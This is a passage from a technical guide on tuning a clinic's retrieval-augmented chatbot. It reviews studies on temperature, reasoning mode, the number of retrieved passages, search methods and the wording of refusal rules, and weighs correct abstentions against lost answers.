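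Another serious drawback of greedy decoding is that models sometimes get stuck in a loop, repeating the same text until they reach the length limit. Roig found this up to 48 times as often at T = 0 as at T = 1. Random sampling gives the model a chance to leave the loop that greedy decoding does not. The problem barely appeared with 32,000-token prompts but was pronounced at 128,000. A clinic that retrieves eight passages of 800 tokens sends only about 6,400 tokens, so its risk is low, but the operator of a chatbot that reads whole manuals should cap the length of replies and count how many reach the cap.

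Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a working retrieval-augmented chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. They ran Llama 3.2 3B on 43 questions at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, three times each. A judge model scored how well the retrieved passages supported each answer, from 0 to 2. The average score stayed between 1.56 and 1.64, with no trend. The chatbot retrieved six of the collection's ten passages for every question, so this was an easy test of retrieval. In the paper's separate comparison of models, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 1.72 at T = 0.3, higher than any average in the temperature test, so some other difference between the two experiments evidently affected the scores more than temperature did.

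Weaker models can be more sensitive to temperature. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) gave four older 7-billion-parameter models 400 questions from each of two medical datasets, along with the relevant text. They split each answer into simple factual statements and measured their similarity to statements in the reference answer and in the supplied text. Most scores changed by only 0.01 or 0.02 between T = 0 and T = 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose answers to consumer health questions fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in similarity to the reference answer and from 0.65 to 0.52 in similarity to the supplied text, which is closer to a measure of faithfulness. Similarity is a rough measure, since an answer with one wrong number can still closely resemble its source. The pattern fits the formula, because raising the temperature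 increases the chance of a wrong token more when the right token has a smaller lead.

Multiple-choice scores show a similar slight decline. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on questions about diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, using 84 configurations. All but 14 of these retrieved facts from a database built from research abstracts. Raising T from 0 to 0.5 lowered the macro-F1 score in 52 configurations, raised it in 23 and left it unchanged in 9. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well a model chooses the right letter. The median change was −0.02, but for Mistral-7B it was −0.12. The study ran each configuration only once at each temperature, so no single change means much. It is stronger evidence that far more scores fell than rose, although the configurations share questions and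 models and so are not independent. The effect may be small because a one-letter reply gives a model only one chance to slip.

In two experiments, the lowest temperature did worse than a higher one. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports results for Qwen-2.5-3B on ELI5, a set of open-ended, long-answer questions, with five retrieved Wikipedia passages each. A judge model rated 38% of the answers correct with greedy decoding (T = 0), 52% at T = 0.5, 48% at T = 1 and none at T = 2. The formula predicts the collapse at T = 2, but the 14-point rise between 0 and 0.5 is harder to interpret. It comes from one small model on one dataset, and the answers' word overlap with the reference answers hardly changed. The judge also rated truth, so the result doesn't show whether the answers became more faithful to the passages. For a version of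 Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had trained to answer more consistently, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 increased judged accuracy on another dataset only from 59% to 60%.

In the other experiment, *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented CVs to suit job advertisements, and counted errors such as software that did not exist at the time of the job. With no safeguards, the average fell from 2.48 errors per CV at T = 0 to 1.80 at T = 1, but the counts varied so much between CVs that this fall could easily be chance. Most of the errors were cloud services from companies that the original job description did not mention. The advertisements had been designed to elicit such additions, and lowering the temperature does not remove that influence.

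When Indukuri and Agrawal added instructions to stick to the facts, along with automatic checks, the average number of errors rose with temperature, from 0.12 to 0.24. The totals were only three and six errors, too few to prove anything. However, four of the six errors involved technology that was too recent for the job, which the instructions had expressly forbidden, compared with one of the three. The model may follow instructions less reliably at higher temperatures. If so, it could also follow a refusal rule less reliably, and an operator who raises the temperature should rerun the unanswerable questions.

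Newer models appear to be just as insensitive to temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 questions in four recent open models, Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.6-35B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each model. The questions tested recall, so the result is only indirect evidence about answering from passages. Evidence on commercial models with supplied text is thinner, because these temperature tests covered only GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind the models now on sale.

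A clinic could run its own comparison, but it would need a large test set to detect an effect of the usual size. If lowering the temperature corrects 3.5% of the answers and spoils 1.5%, the clinic would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the net gain of 2 percentage points. A clinic with 200 questions would do better to pick a low value such as 0 or 0.2, check for obvious problems, and focus on the retrieved passages and the refusal rule.

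### Why zero is not fully repeatable

Operators also choose T = 0 so that the same question always gets the same answer. Greedy decoding guarantees this in principle but not in practice. Roig ran Qwen3 235B at T = 0 on two servers with the same type of processor, and it fabricated answers to 24.0% of the probe questions on one and 21.6% on the other. That gap is larger than the effect of temperature for many models.

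Roig treats the gap as noise and does not trace its cause. The usual explanation for such differences is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the result. In standard arithmetic on most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of its additions. The resulting differences in token scores are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change which token comes first when two are almost tied. The rest of the reply then follows from a different word.

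Software updates can matter more. At T = 0, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4% of the time on one type of hardware and 6.4% on another. Roig suspects that the serving software caused the difference, because the two machines ran versions about two months apart. An operator who uses a company's hosted model may not know when this software is updated. Rerunning a fixed set of test questions every week or so is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody at the clinic has changed a setting.

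Repeatability for one exact wording is also of limited use, because patients word the same question differently. "How long before my gastroscopy do I have to stop eating?" and "When is my last meal before the camera test?" should get the same answer. The consistency study tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and greedy decoding, using five rewordings of each question. Even when every rewording came with the same passages, the answers agreed only 68% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset, according to a judge model. When each rewording triggered its own search, agreement fell to between 48% and 78%, because different wordings often retrieved different passages. Setting the temperature to zero does not address either problem, so the clinic's test set should include several wordings of its most important questions.

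### Models that restrict the setting

Some commercial models no longer give the operator a free choice of temperature. Google's developer guide for Gemini 3 recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause loops or poorer results. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is switched off. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers cannot change the temperature of Claude 4 models while the model is thinking. All three companies have since released newer models, and the rules can change with each one, so the operator needs to check the documentation for the exact model in use. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own servers keep full control of the temperature, because their own software samples the tokens.

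The model's maker, or any service that passes requests on to it, may ignore the temperature setting without returning an error. The operator can check this by sending an open-ended request, such as "Explain what happens during a gastroscopy", twenty times at the lowest permitted temperature and twenty times at the highest. If the setting works, the wording should vary much more at the highest temperature. A question with a one-word answer would not be a good test, since the reply may stay the same at any temperature.

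### Thinking before answering

Where the temperature is fixed, the operator can often still choose whether the model thinks, meaning that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking can change more than temperature can, because the model uses the reasoning it has written to calculate the probabilities of the words that follow, while temperature only reshapes probabilities already calculated. If the model first writes "the gastroscopy leaflet does not mention iron", a refusal becomes much more likely. If it writes "the colonoscopy leaflet says a week, and the two procedures are similar", the unsupported advice becomes more likely.

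Both effects appear in DeclineCraft, the set of Minecraft questions by Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro. With retrieved passages, thinking lowered the correct abstention rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 87.7% to 73.7%, but raised that of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 35.0% to 63.4%. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 53 points to 10.

With thinking on, Gemini correctly abstained less often, but it attempted 96.0% of the answerable questions, up from 78.7%. Whether thinking helps overall depends on how often users ask something the documents do not cover. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, thinking would add about 156 attempts at answerable questions and lose 14 correct abstentions. If 500 are unanswerable, it would add about 87 attempts and lose 70 correct abstentions.

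Whether thinking improves the score depends on the penalty weight λ and the share of questions that are unanswerable. If all the extra attempts are right and each lost abstention becomes a wrong answer, thinking helps at any λ below about 11 when a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, but only below about 1.2 when half are. The limit of 11 is optimistic, and it falls to about 5 if one in ten of the extra attempts is wrong. A clinic that counts one wrong instruction as cancelling nine right ones would then do better with thinking switched off, even though few of its patients' questions are unanswerable.

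Judging the result for Qwen3 8B, which looks like a clear improvement, also requires the share of answerable questions the model attempted with thinking on and with thinking off. Comparing a thinking model with a different model that does not think is weak evidence about the effect of thinking. In Farinas and colleagues' comparison, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote long reasoning but scored 1.64 on a combined scale of support and correctness, below the 1.77 scored by the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers suggest that models lost marks by going beyond the retrieved passages, but these two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to thinking.

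## Choosing how many passages to retrieve

Unlike temperature, retrieval depth (k) changes the prompt itself. A larger k makes the prompt more likely to contain the passage with the answer, but it also brings in more distractors. The extra passages are often worth including if the documents cover the question, but otherwise they cannot supply the answer, and each one adds to the risk of misleading the model.

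### Recall and distractors

The standard measure of the first effect is recall at k. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines it, for one question, as the share of needed passages that rank in the top k. If a needed passage ranks below k, the model cannot recover it by reasoning, however capable it is.

An operator can measure recall without running a language model. The clinic takes 100 answerable test questions, marks the passage that answers each one, runs the search and notes where that passage ranks. Suppose it ranks first for 50 questions, in the top five for 82, in the top ten for 90 and in the top twenty for 94. Raising k from 5 to 10 then retrieves the right passage for eight more questions. Raising it from 10 to 20 does so for another four, but adds ten passages to each of the 100 prompts. The remaining six questions need better search or better splitting of the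 leaflets.

Some questions need two passages, such as the one about an escort after a gastroscopy. If the search finds only one of them, recall is 50% but the context is insufficient, so average recall can overstate how well the search works. For such questions, the clinic should count how often the search finds every needed passage.

Distractors are harder to count, because a passage on the wrong topic may do no harm. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measure how misleading a passage is by showing it to a model on its own, with an instruction to answer the question from it or decline. The distracting effect of a passage without the answer is the probability that the model answers anyway:

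distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage).

They call a passage with a score above 0.8 a hard distractor. The colonoscopy leaflet would probably be a hard distractor for the gastroscopy patient who asks about iron tablets. In a test with five passages, one of them relevant, a single hard distractor cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from about 80% to about 73%, even though the right passage was still in the prompt.

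With embedding search, more than 60% of the questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages. Hard distractors cluster near the top of the ranking, while low-ranked passages have almost no distracting effect. Cutting k from ten to five therefore removes mostly harmless text and keeps the worst distractors. Cuconasu and colleagues found that the stronger retrievers returned more relevant passages but also more misleading ones, presumably because both kinds resemble the question. Even so, with five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 68% of questions correctly using the stronger embedding search, compared with 51% using keyword search.

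### Three older findings, tested again

Much of the usual advice about k, the number of passages to retrieve, comes from three papers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle*, found that models make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt than at either end. Cuconasu and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, found that passages related to the question but lacking the answer lower accuracy, while random passages do not. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, found that accuracy rises and then falls as the number of passages grows.

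A passage's position has only a small effect on accuracy at ordinary retrieval depths. When Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage through five slots among weak distractors, Qwen's accuracy varied only between 79.0% and 82.7%. They then arranged the top five passages from a real search in several ways, including one designed to put the passages most likely to be relevant in the slots the model uses best. No arrangement did significantly better than a random order in any of the four models, which ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters. They attribute this to relevant passages and hard distractors both ranking high, so that an order that favours one also favours the other. The models date from 2024, but these results give operators little reason to spend time on the order of passages.

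The harm from distractors has held up, as the drop from 80% to 73% shows. The evidence on the rise and fall of accuracy is less clear. Pajaziti (2026), in *Building a Reliable Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) System with Hallucination Awareness*, a master's thesis, had GPT-4.1 mini answer 200 questions about some 60 research papers. With the best of three embedding models, the results on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

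| k | Recall | Answer correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.645 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.434 | 0.669 | 0.895 |
| 15 | 0.509 | 0.647 | 0.889 |

Correctness rose and then fell, but the fall was only about four questions in 200, and with the other two embedding models correctness was still rising slowly at 15 passages. The more striking result is that recall nearly doubled while correctness and faithfulness barely changed. This is partly because 50 of the questions had no answer in the papers and 50 were ambiguous, so retrieving more passages could not help much with those. These results don't cover much greater depths, where a long prompt might start to seriously harm the answers.

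### DeclineCraft's questions about missing facts

An average over all questions hides how a chatbot performs when the documents lack the answer. DeclineCraft, which Thakur and colleagues released in October 2026, separates questions the documents can answer from those they can't. They used a snapshot of the Minecraft Wiki from 31 March 2025, with 2,642 pages split into 11,612 passages. A language model wrote 700 questions from those pages and 300 from pages created later, which the search could not reach. Each question opens with a short scenario drawn from the older pages, such as a player riding across the plains, so the search has related passages to find.

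The researchers used a second model to check that the frozen wiki contained answers to the first set of questions but not the second. They also read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones. To check whether the phrasing revealed which set a question belonged to, they removed the names of items and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. It scored 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5.

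One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the wiki had no page on the item until July 2025. The search returns passages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, each with its own value. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only other variants and did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, claimed that the item was not recognised in the game and would provide 0 points, which is a premise denial. Llama 3.3 70B invented a value of 8 without retrieval but declined to answer when given the passages.

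Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some both with and without thinking, which made 40 configurations. The instructions let the models use their own knowledge as well as the passages. In the third column below, a model that judged its first five passages insufficient could request up to two more rounds of searching, each adding up to five passages.

| Mean of 40 configurations | No retrieval | Five passages | Further rounds allowed |
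|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable:** correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| **Unanswerable:** premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| **Unanswerable:** answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| **Answerable:** attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| **Answerable:** accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Five passages helped on both kinds of question. Correct abstention rose significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and fell significantly in none. This is probably because a list of, for instance, four kinds of horse armour shows the model that copper is missing, whereas without the list it has only imprecise information about the game. The models still answered three in ten of the unanswerable questions. A few of those answers were right, because a player can sometimes guess how a new item works from an old one. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B guessed right most often, on about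 20%.

Models also varied widely around these averages. With five passages, the rate of correct abstention ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with this rate, although larger models answered more accurately. A clinic therefore cannot assume that moving to a newer or larger model will fix its iron-tablet problem.

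Further rounds of searching reversed about a quarter of the gain. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point. One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer after its first search. When allowed to continue, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same and described the wrong creature.

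The experiment does not show which part of the procedure caused the problem. Further rounds add passages, change the search terms and make the model assess its own evidence. The model assesses only whether the passages are sufficient, not whether any passage could be. This is reason enough for an operator whose product lets the model search repeatedly to test unanswerable questions with that feature on and off.

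### From one passage to ten

Thakur and colleagues also varied k in a single search, for eight models. The figures below are averages of the paper's results for each model. The share of answerable questions declined is calculated from the paper's combined score for attempts and abstentions.

| k | Correct abstention | Answerable questions declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 14% | 54.7% |
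| 2 | 56.0% | 5% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 3% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 2% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 1% | 72.2% |

As the number of retrieved passages (k) increases, correct abstention declines slowly throughout, while accuracy rises steeply and then levels off. Much of the rise in accuracy comes from better recall. In a sample of 299 answerable questions, the supporting passage ranked first for 46% and in the top five for 91%. Much of the apparent caution at very small k consists of false refusals. The models declined one in seven answerable questions at k = 1, compared with one in fifty at k = 5.

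As with thinking, the benefit of extra passages depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, going from five passages to ten gains the equivalent of about 16 correct answers and loses two or three correct abstentions. If 500 are unanswerable, it gains nine and loses twelve or thirteen. Going from one passage to five is much easier to justify, since even with 500 unanswerable questions it gains about 79 correct answers and loses about 30 correct abstentions.

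Individual models depart a long way from the average:

- Qwen3.5 27B had the highest accuracy at k = 10, 79.9%, up from 58.5% at k = 1, but its correct abstention fell from 43.7% to 26.3%.
- Gemma 4 31B gained almost as much accuracy and lost only three points of correct abstention.
- For Llama 3.3 70B, doubling k from 5 to 10 lowered correct abstention by six points and left accuracy where it was.
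- Qwen3 32B showed no trend in correct abstention at all.

With 300 unanswerable questions, each model's rate has a margin of error of up to about six points either way, so some of these differences are noise. The overall direction is better supported. In a separate comparison of 11 models, correct abstention fell from 56.8% at k = 5 to 51.7% at k = 10, and to 44.9% with further rounds of search. This suggests that part of the damage from repeated searching comes from having more text in the prompt. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of more passages from that of a longer prompt, because the two increase together. All the passages also came from one wiki and were split in the same way.

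### Keyword search, reranking and rewritten queries

If distractors are the problem, an operator might try to improve the ranking without changing k. Thakur and colleagues tested six search methods on 12 models, always with five passages. Their default method merges keyword and embedding results. They also tested it with a reranker, a query-rewriting step, or both. In the rewriting step, another model rewrites the question as three shorter queries.

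| Search method | Correct abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword (BM25) | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embedding | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Keyword and embedding merged | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Merged, with reranker | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Merged, with rewritten queries | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Merged, with both | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Plain keyword search gave the most correct abstentions and the least accurate answers. This fits Cuconasu and colleagues' finding that stronger retrievers also return more convincing distractors. Adding both the reranker and the rewritten queries lowered correct abstention for all 12 models, but the effects were small. Only three of 60 comparisons between the merged search and an alternative, each made within a single model, were statistically significant. The 12 models also read the same retrieved passages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be. This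 evidence is too weak to justify removing a reranker. Rewriting queries is harder to justify here, since on its own it improved neither accuracy nor correct abstention.

The wording of the question made a larger difference than most of these additions. When the researchers removed the opening scenario and left only the question, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, and it increased in all ten models tested. The scenario had drawn in passages about horses and plains that were unrelated to the missing fact. Patients also include background in their questions. Someone who mentions that she had a colonoscopy last year, takes iron and now has a gastroscopy booked is more likely to retrieve the colonoscopy leaflet than someone who asks only the question. The clinic's unanswerable test questions should therefore include some of this background.

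### Why another study found fewer refusals

Joren and colleagues seem to contradict DeclineCraft. When they added retrieved passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 84.1% to 52% of questions, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. They concluded that extra context makes a model less able to decline when it should, perhaps because any context makes it more confident.

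The two studies count refusals on different kinds of questions. Joren and colleagues count every refusal, and all their questions have known answers. Their count therefore falls when a model that declined without documents answers correctly with them, which is the purpose of retrieval. DeclineCraft's correct abstention rate covers only questions whose answers are missing. Refusals on its answerable questions also fell, from 9.4% to 2.7%.

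Whether adding passages raises or lowers the total number of refusals depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. With DeclineCraft's average rates, if 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, adding five passages lowers the number of refusals from about 98 to 54. If 300 are unanswerable, it raises the number from about 117 to 188. The effect reverses at roughly 15% unanswerable. In both cases the chatbot improves, refusing more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the answerable ones, so the total refusal rate is a poor measure of whether retrieval is working.

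The starting refusal rates also differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents, so its refusal rate could only fall, while DeclineCraft's models seldom declined without them, so theirs could rise substantially. Joren and colleagues' concern still applies, but more narrowly, to questions with insufficient passages. Some of their questions had known answers but came with such passages, and the models often answered these incorrectly. DeclineCraft's models failed in the same way when they answered 29.8% of unanswerable questions.

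### A different k for each question

A fixed k gives the fasting question as many passages as a question that draws on four leaflets. One alternative is to cut off the list where the reranker's scores drop sharply. If the top passages score 0.94, 0.91, 0.89, 0.42 and 0.40, the program keeps the first three.

Pajaziti tested this with a minimum of three passages and a maximum of 15. With the best embedding model, the program passed on an average of 5.4 passages. Recall was 0.475, against 0.283 for a fixed k of 5, and correctness rose from 0.645 to 0.666, close to the 0.669 reached with a fixed k of 10. Faithfulness was 0.905, against 0.890, although GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the answers and judged their faithfulness.

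Part of the improvement credited to the variable k comes from the reranker, which the fixed setting lacked. Another of Pajaziti's configurations used a reranker and rewritten queries with a fixed k of 5, and reached a recall of 0.450 and a correctness of 0.662. The variable k adds little to those scores. The thesis has no run with only the reranker and a fixed k, which would show how much the variable k contributes.

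The variable k may also cause problems with unanswerable questions. When no passage answers the question, the scores may fall gradually with no clear gap, and the program then keeps more passages. The patient asking about iron tablets could get 15 barely relevant passages, while the patient asking about fasting gets three. In Pajaziti's results, correctness on the 50 unanswerable questions was 0.717 with the variable k and 0.751 with ten passages and no reranker. With so few questions, that difference is weak evidence either way. A lower maximum, such as eight, would limit the risk.

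A large score gap also does not reliably mean that the answer will be right. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested this on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes some reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B answered 1,384 questions from the top five documents of a keyword search. The researchers measured how often a correctly answered question had a larger score gap than a wrongly answered one. This happened 57% of the time for the gap over the top five documents and 59% for the gap over the top 25, where chance would give 50%. The highest score alone did no better, at 57%. Scores may separate good passages from bad more cleanly on simple questions about leaflets, but the clinic would have to check that on its own questions.

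### Searches that can come back empty

Embedding search always returns the k nearest passages, however far away they are. A query about iron tablets and gastroscopies returns the colonoscopy leaflet, with no sign that the search failed. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes LogicalRAG, a system that lets the model write stricter queries using AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases. It retrieves only the passages that satisfy the query, then ranks them by keyword. The query *iron AND gastroscopy* returns nothing if no passage contains both words.

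One test compared LogicalRAG with a system that followed the same steps but merged keyword and embedding search. It used 400 questions from each of three datasets, made unanswerable by deleting the passages that supported the answers. Both systems used Qwen3.5-Plus and could search up to eight times. LogicalRAG refused 82.8% of the questions, compared with 76.7% for the other system, and gave wrong answers to 8.3%, compared with 12.8%. It refused more often on all three datasets. The remaining replies were correct despite the deletions, in most cases probably because the model had learned the answers in training.

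Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model receiving empty search results, because finding nothing after several precise queries is good evidence that the answer is absent. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately. LogicalRAG also drops embedding search, and DeclineCraft's models declined more often with keyword search even though they never received an empty result. Fewer convincing distractors could explain part of the gain.

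The loss in accuracy varied with the collection. On a copy of Wikipedia, the two systems scored about the same, at 71.7% and 71.6%. On collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages, which are closer in size to the clinic's 1,200, LogicalRAG scored 78.4% and the other system 80.7%. Most of that loss came from the dataset whose questions require the most steps. Smaller models were also worse at using the query language, and with Qwen3.5-4B, LogicalRAG trailed by about three points even on Wikipedia.

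An empty result can also mean that the query used the wrong word. A leaflet that uses the terms "ferrous sulfate" and "endoscopy" will not match *iron AND gastroscopy*, and a chatbot that stops there makes a false refusal. The model has to try synonyms before it declines to answer, for example *(iron OR "ferrous sulfate") AND (gastroscopy OR endoscopy)*. The clinic can list common alternatives in the chatbot's instructions. When it measures how often the chatbot declines, it can include questions in patients' own words, such as "camera test".

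## Writing the rule that tells the model to decline

The prompt needs a refusal rule, an instruction to decline questions that the retrieved passages don't answer. The rule is often a single sentence, and adding it can stop a model from answering most such questions. The number of good answers lost to the rule varies greatly between models, and it does little to prevent errors when a passage is itself wrong.

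### Four grades of instruction

The wordings below are examples for the clinic, from the loosest instruction to the most demanding.

| Grade | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| No rule | "Answer the patient's question. Here are some leaflet extracts." |
| Restricted sources | "Answer only from the leaflet extracts below." |
| Permission to decline | "Answer only from the leaflet extracts below. If they do not contain enough information, say so and give the ward's telephone number." |
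| Judgement first | "First write down what the extracts say about the question and whether that is enough to answer it. If it is, answer from the extracts. If not, say so and give the ward's telephone number." |

An instruction to use only the given sources doesn't cover what the model should do when they don't contain the answer. A model asked the iron-tablet question must either break that restriction or read more into the colonoscopy leaflet than it says, unless it is also allowed to decline. Under "judgement first", the model assesses the passages in writing before it answers, so the assessment can influence the answer.

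Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three older OpenAI models with and without a rule permitting them to decline. Ten of the 50 questions came with text that answered them. The models should have declined the other 40, because the text was empty, lacked the answer or gave two contradictory answers, or because the prompt demanded a confident answer that nothing supported. Without the rule, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 25 of these 40 questions, GPT-4o-mini 19 and GPT-4o 15. With the rule, GPT-3.5-turbo answered two and the others none.

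GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined one of the ten answerable questions under the rule. One refusal in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so this test shows that the rule works but gives almost no information about how often it makes a model decline answerable questions.

Hintsanen also gave the models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, without any source text. All three models answered every question when they had no rule. With the rule, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. Hintsanen counts every answer as a failure, even if it is true, so the test measures how well a model obeys the rule when it could answer from what it learned in training. A small or old model may obey the rule only some of the time.

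### The same questions with good, missing and false passages

A larger experiment, GRAB-RAG, gives each model the same questions with different passages, so any change in refusals comes from the passages. Yohanes Andre Setiawan describes it in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026). It tests Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all at temperature zero. Half of the 1,000 questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that mostly ask for one fact. The other half come from HotpotQA, where the answer usually depends on two passages.

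Each prompt contains five passages, in one of four conditions:

- **Supportive:** every passage helps to answer the question. Few questions have five such passages, so the prompt repeats the one or two available.
- **Degraded:** three of the five places hold supporting passages and two hold distractors.
- **Missing:** all five are distractors that the search ranked highly.
- **Misleading:** four are distractors, and the fifth is a supporting passage with the answer replaced by a wrong one.

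For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, a program replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with "Anne Archer" throughout the passage. It could make a clean replacement for only 532 of the 1,000 questions. The model should answer in the first two conditions and decline in the last two.

Setiawan compared five policies. The baseline restricts the model to the supplied context and has no instruction about declining. The explicit rule adds that the model should abstain if "the context does not contain enough information to answer the question". In the third policy, the model reasons step by step about whether the context is sufficient before it decides whether to abstain. The last two policies add a second pass to the explicit rule, in which the model answers the question without any passages. One of these policies then compares the two answers, and the other compares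 the second answer with the passages.

The table shows the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets. The "missing" column averages the separate results and covers only the 532 questions that also have a misleading version.

| Policy | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted sources | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Explicit rule | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
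| Sufficiency first | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Second pass, answers compared | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Second pass, passages checked | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

With the explicit rule, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing. They seldom did so under the baseline either. Most of the 6.2% comes from Phi on Natural Questions, where it answered 26.7% of the questions, while Llama and Qwen stayed below 4% on both datasets. One likely reason for the low baseline rate is that every prompt, including the baseline, gave the model the option to decline by requiring a fixed reply format whose first field had to be "answer" or "abstain". An operator whose software needs structured replies could use such a field as a simple refusal rule, although the experiment did not test the field separately.

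The same sentence affected the models very differently. On supportive passages, the explicit rule lowered Phi's answer rate from 87% to 60%, Llama's from 96% to 89% and Qwen's from 92% to 89%, so Phi accounts for about three-quarters of the average fall. Phi also answered half as many misleading questions, 28% instead of 56%, but much of that apparent improvement came from declining more often in general.

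Setiawan's measure of false refusals leaves some of them out. It counts refusals only among questions that the model answers correctly from supportive passages under the explicit rule, so the explicit rule's rate on those passages is zero by definition. On degraded passages, the rate is 2.2% under the baseline, 8.7% under the explicit rule and 11.5% under "sufficiency first". An operator comparing two rules should use the answerable questions as the denominator for both.

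### Whether the lost answers were worth keeping

Under the explicit rule, the models declined 378 questions with supportive passages that they had answered under the baseline. Of those baseline answers, 205 (54.2%) had been wrong and 173 (45.8%) right. On the penalty score, where one wrong answer cancels λ right ones, the rule gains 205λ points and loses 173. It therefore pays if

205λ > 173, or λ > 173/205 ≈ 0.84.

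By this count, the rule is worth having even if a wrong answer does slightly less harm than a right answer does good. But the scoring program marked an answer right only if it matched the reference exactly, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. Of the 205 answers marked wrong, only 71 had no word in common with the reference, and Setiawan describes the other 134 as near-misses. If a reader would have accepted all 134, the rule suppressed 307 right answers to prevent 71 wrong ones, and it is worth having only if λ exceeds 307/71, or about 4.3. The true threshold probably lies between the two figures.

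For a fasting time, where the clinic's staff might set λ at 9, the explicit rule is worth using on either count. For parking, where λ might be 1, whether it is worth using depends on how many near-misses a patient would find useful. The staff could find out by reading the answers that their own rule suppresses, which takes an hour or two and doesn't rely on a string comparison.

These calculations cover only questions that the passages answer. Suppose the passages lack the answer for 200 of 1,000 questions. At the average rates in GRAB-RAG, the rule also prevents about 12 unsupported answers to those 200, which lowers the 0.84 threshold to about 0.7 and the 4.3 threshold to about 2.7. The reduction would be larger for a model that often answers when evidence is missing, as Phi did on Natural Questions.

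### Judging sufficiency first

On average, the "sufficiency first" policy lowered the share of misleading questions answered only slightly further, from 41.6% to 37.8%. All of that reduction came from Phi. For Llama and Qwen together, the share stayed at about 48%. Setiawan concludes that reasoning about sufficiency mostly adds over-caution.

The reply format weakens that conclusion. It has four fields in a fixed order: the decision, the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. Each model was told to reason first but had to choose "answer" or "abstain" before writing any reasoning. The experiment shows that telling a model to think about sufficiency has little effect when it must write its decision first, but not what happens when it writes its assessment before the decision.

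An operator who wants to try "judgement first" should therefore put the assessment in the first field and the decision after it. The software can hide the assessment from the patient. This order could still make correct abstention more or less frequent, since thinking raised it in some of DeclineCraft's models and lowered it in others.

### Evidence that is present but wrong

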